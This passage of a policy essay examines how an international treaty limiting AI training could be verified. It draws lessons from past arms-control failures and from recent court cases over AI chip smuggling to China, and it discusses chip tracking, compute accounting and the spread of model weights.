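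The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and fear it could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research.

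Three shorter studies came out of a two-day event at Uppsala University in April 2026, where about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students analysed data on past treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, is one of them. It examined 99 checking mechanisms in 33 treaties and recommends a new international organisation that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

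| Proposal | What it would check | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Chips used for very large training runs | Such training needs thousands of specialised chips, and engineers can find checks that protect secrets |
| Wasil and colleagues | Compliance in general, through inspections and continuous monitoring | Governments will accept more access if they see more danger |
| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are, what they train and how models perform in tests | Leaders strongly want an agreement, and the chip supply chain stays narrow |
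| Baker and colleagues | What thousands of chips do over several months | Engineers can finish and secure technology that does not yet fully exist |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training and research | The United States and China both come to fear superintelligence, and AI progress still depends on many chips |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Electricity, chip exports and cloud use, then suspicious sites | Governments have already agreed a treaty, and violations show up as unusual data |

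The political assumptions are at least as doubtful as the technical ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments did not yet have the will to adopt their treaty. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that governments could begin with voluntary steps to build confidence.

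### Whether three failures are a fair sample

The Soviet, Iraqi and Khan cases are well known because verification failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. The wider nuclear record is better. Baker lists seven countries that sought nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a weapon while a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it acquired one. No country is known to have taken a bomb's worth of material from a plant under the safeguards the treaty requires.

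The US-Russian treaties with extensive inspections produced just one allegation of serious secret cheating, over a Russian missile. American officials made the accusation about five years after the missile's development began, but Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of them five years after that.

The record looks worse if one counts only the countries that tried to cheat. By Baker's account, ordinary safeguards missed secret work in six of the seven, and early inspections exposed a false declaration only in North Korea. Most treaty members have probably never tried to build a bomb, so the three failures are a much better guide to what happens when a determined government cheats under weak rules than to how members usually behave.

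Stronger nuclear rules have hardly faced that test. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while accepting the wider access introduced in 1997. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites there, at least partly because of tips from other governments. But for 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared work in 60 of the 132 countries with wider access.

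Nobody can count the cheating that remains secret. If each secret programme has a chance e of eventually becoming known, and n programmes are known, the true number is roughly:

n / e

With seven known programmes, the estimate is about 8 if e is 90% and 14 if e is 50%. Historians cannot measure e because they cannot count programmes they do not know about.

Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes remain hidden. A government that wants to deter enemies or gain prestige has to let others know about its bomb, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason applies less well to AI, because a government could use a forbidden model for espionage or weapons research without telling anyone, much as the Soviet Union built up its germ weapons without publicly threatening to use them.

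The sample may also exaggerate the importance of insiders. Pasechnik's defection is one reason the Soviet programme is known, and a programme from which nobody defected might still be secret.

The Uppsala researchers avoided part of this problem by studying treaties instead of violations. Wan and colleagues scored 31 agreements on six features, including the inspectors' independence, whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranked fourth, with a score of 49, behind three treaties between Washington and Moscow. The scores measure how demanding the rules are, but the study did not compare them with known violations, so it does not show whether demanding rules catch more cheats.

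Strict rules did not make the agreements last, either. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Most arms-control agreements never had strong verification rules. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues classified 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight at all. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The researchers fear that a treaty on military AI will, like the Biological Weapons Convention, rely on voluntary reports that nobody checks. These figures suggest that weak rules are at least as great a danger to an AI treaty as a state that can evade strong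 ones.

### Dual-use sites and hidden purposes

A data centre, like a Soviet vaccine plant, is hard to judge by appearance because the same equipment can be used for permitted or forbidden work. Satellites can show the data centre's size and heat, and cameras inside can show rows of machines, but neither can show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

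Baker counts dual use as a similarity between nuclear technology and AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons, because the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Biological weapons already pose this difficulty, since a vaccine maker may lawfully grow anthrax. They are therefore a closer comparison for AI than chemical weapons are, which is discouraging for an AI treaty.

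Nuclear inspectors have often been able to determine with an instrument whether a weapon was allowed. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument yet exists that all experts would accept as a test of whether an AI model is dangerous.

An AI treaty can avoid some of this difficulty by setting numerical limits, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would then have to count operations, which is difficult, but they would not have to judge anyone's intentions.

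However, the draft still raises some questions of purpose. It allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and it bans research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Officials would have to decide which research did so, and inspectors would have much the same difficulty judging purpose as visitors to a germ-defence laboratory.

### Whether insiders would talk

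Intelligence agencies and their informants have been essential to finding secret nuclear sites. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers.

Researchers disagree about how far an AI treaty could rely on insiders. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these would be, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet record supports the more cautious view, since few employees had full clearance and no insider gave the West a full account of Biopreparat until 1989.

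A state might find it harder to hide a treaty violation from AI engineers than from bioweapons workers. A technician who grew bacteria under a code number might not know that they were for a weapon, but an engineer who runs a huge training job can probably see that it is huge. If the treaty bans the job because of its size, the engineer already knows the fact that makes it a violation. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a secret project may need fewer engineers than it would have a few years ago.

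The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and it estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That is few enough to make interviews practical. But the treaty also lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. With a government minder in the room, a Soviet scientist would have been very unlikely to describe a secret programme.

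### Accounts built from supplier records

Foreign suppliers' records helped UNSCOM expose the gap in Iraq's account of its growth media. Baker describes a similar discovery in Syria, which said it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping papers listed its intended use as acid filtration.

This method should work better for AI chips than it did for germs. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Unlike bacteria, chips do not multiply, and each can carry a unique number. Inspectors could pick random numbers from a data centre's list and ask to see those chips.

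The accounts would be weaker for a country that makes its own chips. China is developing its own supply chain, which, like Soviet industry, would leave fewer records abroad. Inspectors would also have to find chips sold before the treaty and any smuggled afterwards.

The draft does guard against a repeat of Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991. Governments would have to treat broken and surplus chips as working until officials certified their destruction, and could destroy them only under supervision.

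Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they had been doing, so inspectors would need a second account, of computing time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running efficiently, would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. That is about 280,000 chip-hours. A declared data centre with 10,000 such chips has far more time available in a year:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 87.6 million chip-hours

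A forbidden run would take up about 0.3% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the centre's work to be sure of noticing it. A run a hundred times larger would take up about 32% and would be much harder to hide. Such accounts therefore seem more useful for catching very large violations than for enforcing a low limit.

### Chips and electricity make a large project easier to find

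Biopreparat's laboratories could pass as ordinary institutes because germ research needs little special equipment. Large AI training needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes cheating easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

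The uncertain range matters because 1,000 chips could reach the draft's limit in about 12 days. A model trained to that limit would not necessarily be dangerous, since the limit is deliberately low and some pre-treaty models had already exceeded it. But a government could keep the chips running for much longer.

Fujimoto and Benz are less confident that size will expose a cheat. They point out that nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI advances also come from small laboratories and computing clusters. Scher and Thiergart fear that a government could also divide one training run among many smaller sites. If they are right, the large data centres that satellites photograph today are poor evidence of what a cheat would build after a treaty banned them.

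The advantage also shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips now, it would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The draft restricts research partly to stop this. But a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large data centres, so as the number of chips needed falls, inspecting AI becomes more like inspecting biology.

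Scher and colleagues also judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors might have to monitor how a government uses models it already has, which the draft's designers consider much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

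### Deleted models leave no fragments

Much of the best evidence in the older cases, such as the preserved tissue from Sverdlovsk and the traces of VX on Iraqi warheads, survived for years.

A forbidden AI model is a file of numbers. A government can delete it and use the same chips for something lawful, which makes past cheating harder to prove. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of sampling dust for uranium. Electricity records and the memories of staff might remain, but inspectors would learn little from them about what the model could do.

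Baker and colleagues suggest chips that log their own activity as a partial answer. Such a log could outlast the model, but only if the system was in place before the violation and the government could not tamper with it. The log would be valuable because, unlike the documents that Iraqi officials invented, it would not come from the government under suspicion.

Deletion also makes it hard for a government that decides to obey to prove that it has. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons, but it had fragments to show. A government that confessed to training a forbidden model and then deleted it could not show that it had kept no copy.

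### Private firms do most of the work

Government organisations ran the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, but private companies do most of the leading AI work. Fujimoto and Benz treat this as a major difference from nuclear weapons. Baker sees more similarity, because nuclear inspectors already visit many privately owned power plants.

Private ownership probably makes cheating easier to detect. Companies have investors and customers, and their employees can leave for a competitor, which Soviet scientists could not. This helps only while the work stays in companies. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to play a major part in future AI projects, and a government that planned to cheat could move the work into a closed military laboratory. It could also hide the work inside an organisation that sold real products, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

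AI companies also compete with inspectorates for staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspectorate that cannot hire people who understand the work may miss violations that are in plain view.

### The cost of abstaining and of admitting inspectors

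American officials accepted weak verification of the germ-weapons ban because they thought the weapons had little military use. That reasoning would not hold for AI, which has great commercial and military value. A government might gain far more from a secret AI project than from anthrax, so deterring it would require a better chance of detection or a heavier penalty.

A government that secretly built a forbidden AI model would give up much of the commercial profit, because a company could not openly sell the model without revealing that it exists. The government would still gain military and scientific advantages, which may be large enough to motivate cheating.

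Commercial value also gives companies a reason to keep inspectors out, which makes cheating harder to detect. Wasil and colleagues cite the American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 as an example of putting secrecy before transparency. Business secrets were only one reason for the rejection, as the American negotiator also argued that a cheat could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". An AI treaty could face the same objection, because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside declared sites.

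Baker thinks governments could manage the cost. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost a similar amount or less if the treaty covered only very large projects. The estimate is from 2023, and the AI industry has grown a great deal since.

Wan and colleagues are more doubtful. They consider deep access to AI systems and training data much harder to carry out and justify than simple reporting rules. They may be right about the near future, but their own data show that governments can change their minds. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the early 1970s because it feared espionage, but by 1987 it had agreed to some of the most intrusive inspections in the study.

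### A violation may matter within months

UNIDIR's test requires detection in time for others to respond. The West took about 15 years to get an inside account of the Soviet programme, and inspectors took four years to get a fuller account from Iraq. Those delays were not disastrous, partly because neither government used the weapons in a major war during that time. Under an AI treaty, there might be much less time to detect a violation and respond.

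The IAEA schedules its inspections to catch missing material before anyone could turn it into a bomb, which usually means a visit every one, three or twelve months. If 10,000 H100s ran efficiently, they could complete a training run a hundred times the draft's limit in about four months. The draft would have governments update their lists of chips every 90 days, so the lists alone could leave other countries only weeks to react. For this reason, the draft also calls for continuous on-site monitoring.

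The short time makes useful detection harder, even when a programme is likely to be found eventually. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. By contrast, the inspection rules of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely work.

Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a firm will to enforce the treaty could stop a cheat in time. They considered a slower but safer alternative of shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them. A cheating country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed. They rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. The choice depends on how quickly other governments would act on a warning, and the older cases are not reassuring. Britain and the United States protested privately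 to Moscow about half a year after Pasechnik defected.

### Access without a defeat

Iraq accepted UNSCOM's powers because it had lost a war and faced a threat of further attack. No leading AI power is in that position. The United States and China would have to agree to inspections, and either could later withdraw, so cheating would be harder to detect than it was in Iraq.

Powerful countries have sometimes chosen to accept close inspection. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. If Wan and colleagues are right that a balance between the two sides made such arrangements possible, the United States and China might reach a similar arrangement over AI.

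Wan and colleagues, who surveyed 128 agreements, are less hopeful. They argue that the political conditions for such treaties disappeared after the Cold War. The US-Soviet missile treaties also had a gap that would matter for AI, because inspectors visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other means.

The British, American and Russian visits of the 1990s are probably a closer precedent for an AI treaty than the inspections in Iraq. They took place by consent between nuclear powers, each side demanded access in return, and Russia never opened its military institutes. The draft AI treaty could repeat two weaknesses of that period.

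One is the power to block an inspection. The draft has a council decide on challenge inspections, and that council would at first consist of the United States and China and could act only by consensus. If the consensus rule covers inspections of the council's own members, each could veto a search of its own territory, as the Soviet Union could in the Security Council. The chemical weapons treaty has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

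But somebody still has to request the inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because they found that countries do not make formal challenges when the suspect has a powerful protector.

The draft's other weakness is that it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to data centres that matter for national security and relies more on automated checks there. Governments would probably refuse to sign without an exception like this, but a government that wanted to cheat would know to put its secret project in one of those data centres.

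## Private supply networks and AI: what carries over and what does not

A government that wanted to break an AI treaty could buy from private suppliers instead of making everything itself, as Iran and Libya did when they bought centrifuges from A.Q. Khan. Smugglers already run this kind of trade in advanced AI chips, shipping them to China without the export licences that the United States has required since October 2022. AI models are harder to compare with anything Khan sold, because anyone who has a copy can make another.

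### Chip smuggling in court papers

The largest American case concerns servers, the computers that hold AI chips. Prosecutors have charged three men, including Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false papers named it as the final user. The servers often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

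EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during a check in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real machines had already left for China and the team was looking at non-working replicas. Before a US government inspection that December, a broker named Willy Sun and others loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas. Security cameras recorded them. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large.

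The replicas are a warning for any AI treaty that relies on counting chips. Besides checking serial numbers on the outside of a box, inspectors would need to switch the machines on and have them do a calculation that a replica could not.

The other well-documented cases, described in three Department of Justice announcements, are smaller. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* covers a Houston company whose owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. In a related scheme, workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) concerns Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order that failed.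 Apart from the guilty pleas, these are accusations that no court has yet tested.

| Case | Goods | Alleged route or disguise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | Taiwan, then a Southeast Asian company, then China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer, California | About $300 million of servers | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, then China | Prosecutors charged the owner in October 2026 |
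| Houston network | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | False buyers and labels, then China and Hong Kong | Agents seized over $50 million in goods and cash |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips delivered | Malaysia and Thailand | Agents stopped two later shipments, including 50 H200s |
| Thai order | 750 servers for $170 million | Companies in Thailand as supposed buyers | The sale fell through |
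| Taiwan indictment | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China | Illegal sales from Taiwan | Prosecutors charged nine people |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds that four of these cases each involved a front company, forged papers and a port in Southeast Asia. The front companies and forged papers do recur, but the Justice Department's account of the Houston case mentions no such port.

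The announcements seldom explain how investigators first learned of a scheme. The Thai order is an exception, because the sellers became suspicious. One of the accused asked the server company to copy two colleagues into an email about a compliance review. The company noticed that one of the colleagues worked for a firm based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the user in Thailand.

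Official monitoring exposed another suspect. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed together the next month. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company.

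### How many chips get through

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but most of the smuggling has probably never reached a court. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites indictments and press investigations that point to diverted or missing chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Including undetected smuggling, the paper estimates a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power.

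The lower end of that range is fairly solid because it rests on reported cases. The upper end depends on how much smuggling remains hidden, which is as hard to estimate as the number of secret weapons programmes. An earlier study from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

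Customs records offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports:

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion unexplained

UN inspectors in Iraq used the same method when they compared suppliers' records with the growth media they could find. The Malaysian gap is weaker evidence, because two countries' customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that only pass through a port. Still, the gap is consistent with the routes described in the court papers.

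### What the smugglers share with Khan's brokers

Khan's network relied on false end-user certificates, and one of the men behind the Thai order signed a form certifying that the servers were not for China. Somebody in Dubai relabelled Khan's centrifuge parts "used machinery", and the Houston smugglers called their chips generic computer parts. Both trades also used countries where the paperwork was easy. The shipments in the California case were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries needed no American licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left.

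Chip smuggling is harder to stop than Khan's network for two reasons. First, a smuggled server arrives finished and works once plugged in, whereas Libya's centrifuge plant never ran because one supplier could not make the rotors. Second, chip smuggling has no central figure. Gregory Allen told the US Congress in 2025 that journalists had interviewed members of eight separate smuggling networks. Arresting Khan and his partners broke up a business that few others could replace, but arresting one chip smuggler leaves the others in place.

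Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can also rent them in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. Libya could hardly have done the same with centrifuges. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

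### Few makers, many sellers

The main argument that governments could control chips better than centrifuge parts is that so few companies make chips. Thousands of machine shops could have turned aluminium tubes for Khan, so no single company could have cut him off. But when American investigators wanted to know what Megaspeed had bought, they could ask Nvidia, which soon put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

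The smuggling figures seriously challenge this argument, because hundreds of thousands of chips seem to have reached China even though few companies make them. After leaving the factory, chips pass through many more hands, including server companies, resellers and cloud firms. Smuggled chips are also easy to hide among legal sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the leading designers' chips total 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of that, so an account of the world's chips could be 97% complete and still miss every smuggled one.

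A narrow supply chain also gives a few employees great power. Taiwanese prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in the B300 case, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If that charge and the one against Liaw are true, smugglers had help inside the companies whose records an inspectorate would rely on.

Supporters of chip tracking can fairly point out that the American rules governed sales but did little to follow chips afterwards, and that China had no duty to help enforce them. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, both governments would track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence about weak export controls than about the proposed tracking system, which nobody has built.

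That system would still have to find the chips that smugglers have already delivered. China's government may not know where they all are, and owners who declared them would be admitting to illegal purchases. Iraq's leaders faced a similar choice and submitted incomplete declarations. An amnesty for smuggled chips at the start of a treaty would probably produce more honest declarations, though the United States would find it hard to accept.

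Future chips could also help to report their own location. In one method that Scher and Thiergart discuss, servers around the world send a chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and it has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 150 km × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A replica without the key could not respond. But a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Malaysia to respond for a chip in Shenzhen, so the method depends on how well the chip resists tampering.

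All this matters less as China makes more of its own chips. Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The chips have many defects, which make large training runs harder but not impossible.

### When governments tolerate the trade

Khan's business lasted partly because the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and Pakistan did not look closely at Khan, a national hero. Governments also have mixed motives for stopping chip smuggling. Beijing has called the American controls "economic coercion" and has little reason to police a trade that supplies its own companies. None of the American charges shows that the Chinese government organised the smuggling.

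American policy has also been inconsistent. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China on the same day in December 2025 that the Justice Department announced the Houston case. The smugglers in that case had been dealing in H200s. Once some sales are legal, an inspector who finds an H200 in a Chinese data centre cannot tell from the chip alone whether it was sold under a licence.

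Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the US government tightened its chip export rules in November 2026. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer's ultimate owner is American. To restrict renting, the rule also requires a licence if a supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. It counts linked data centres together to stop operators from staying under the limit by splitting the work among several sites.

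### Models that need no smuggler

The same rule removed the American export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. American officials were therefore tightening control of chips while giving up a special control on the models trained on them.

Model weights differ from everything in Khan's catalogue. Libya received nearly all the drawings for a bomb but could not have made the components. Someone who obtains a file of weights has the finished machine, apart from the chips and some ordinary software, and can copy the file at almost no cost.

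The buyer also doesn't need a supplier like Khan, because many companies lawfully publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models were about three months behind the leading closed ones. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so companies may have stronger ones. Even so, a government that can wait a few months has little reason to pay a smuggler for a model.

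Small users could run such models without attracting much attention. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1,280 gigabytes, just enough for the model and some working space. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also sets its limit for chips outside monitored sites at 16. The methods that Baker and colleagues propose are for much larger projects and would not cover a user this small.

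Recovering a published model is close to impossible, because even if officials deleted 99% of the copies, the remaining holders could replace them within days. By contrast, seizing 99% of a country's smuggled chips would remove 99% of the computing power those chips provide.

### Theft and imitation

Companies usually do not publish the most capable models, so a secret supplier of these could still be useful. Khan began as an insider, and technology companies face similar risks from their own employees. *Justice Department Announces Five Cases* includes a defendant charged over Apple's self-driving car technology, who fled to China and was believed to be working for a competitor there. That case did not involve the weights of a leading AI model, but an employee with enough access could copy those too, and a state's hackers might do so from abroad.

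The file's size helps defenders somewhat. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy 1,000 gigabytes in a little over two hours. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take about three months, giving security staff far longer to notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth of outside connections to stop groups of chips from joining a forbidden training run while still letting them send out text. The same limit would also slow theft.

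However, inspections could make theft easier. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose the secrets it is meant to protect, and they want monitoring devices that both sides have examined. Nuclear inspectors have to guard bomb designs for the same reason, although someone who stole a design still had to build the bomb.

A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends an existing model large numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China is expanding this practice to get around the chip controls. A company can close the accounts of customers it suspects of distillation, but their questions may look much like ordinary use.

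### What a copy cannot supply

The best argument for limiting computing power even when weights spread freely is that a copy's usefulness depends on the chips available to run it. Sixteen H100s might serve a few people, but running thousands of copies at once, to do research or attack many computer networks, would take a large data centre that inspectors have a fair chance of finding. Training a better model also takes data, skilled people and many more chips. In that respect, the owner of a copied model resembles Libya, which could buy centrifuges but could not design better ones.

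How reassuring this is depends on the danger a treaty is meant to prevent. If governments mainly fear a much more powerful future system, they can let existing models circulate and concentrate on large training runs. If they fear that a small group will use a model to help make a weapon, controls on large data centres will not prevent that, because one copy on a few chips may be enough. The comparison with Libya also weakens as models improve, because a capable model can write software and explain technical work that its owner does not understand.

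### Which of the measures after Khan would help

Governments responded to the Khan affair with new export laws, including those required by Security Council resolution 1540, and by cooperating more closely to stop illicit shipments. Most of these measures suit AI chips fairly well but are poorly suited to model weights.

| Measure | For AI chips | For model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against private trafficking in every country | Would cover transit countries that now have weak rules | Could punish a thief but not recover the copies |
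| Licences for any suspicious export | Would let officials stop a doubtful sale | Useless once the weights are public |
| Searches of cargo in transit | Agents have already seized chips this way | No cargo to search |
| Shared export records | Would reveal gaps like the one in Malaysia's trade | No record of copies made after a download |
| Wider access for inspectors | Could confirm that chips are where their owner says | Could test security before a theft but not find hidden copies |

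The biggest weakness of chip controls is that somebody has to enforce them, which was also a weakness of export laws after Khan. Two companies stopped the Thai order by asking simple questions, while the replicas apparently fooled Super Micro's auditors. An international inspectorate with its own records from the chip factories would depend less on sellers' honesty and would have a better starting figure than UNSCOM ever had in Iraq.

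Governments would have to control model weights before they leave the developer. They could require strong security for the most dangerous models, forbid their publication, or prevent their training. A ban on publication would be easy to check because anyone can see a public download, but it would not affect models already in circulation and would seriously harm researchers and small companies. Governments that tolerate open models for commercial advantage would also have to agree to it.
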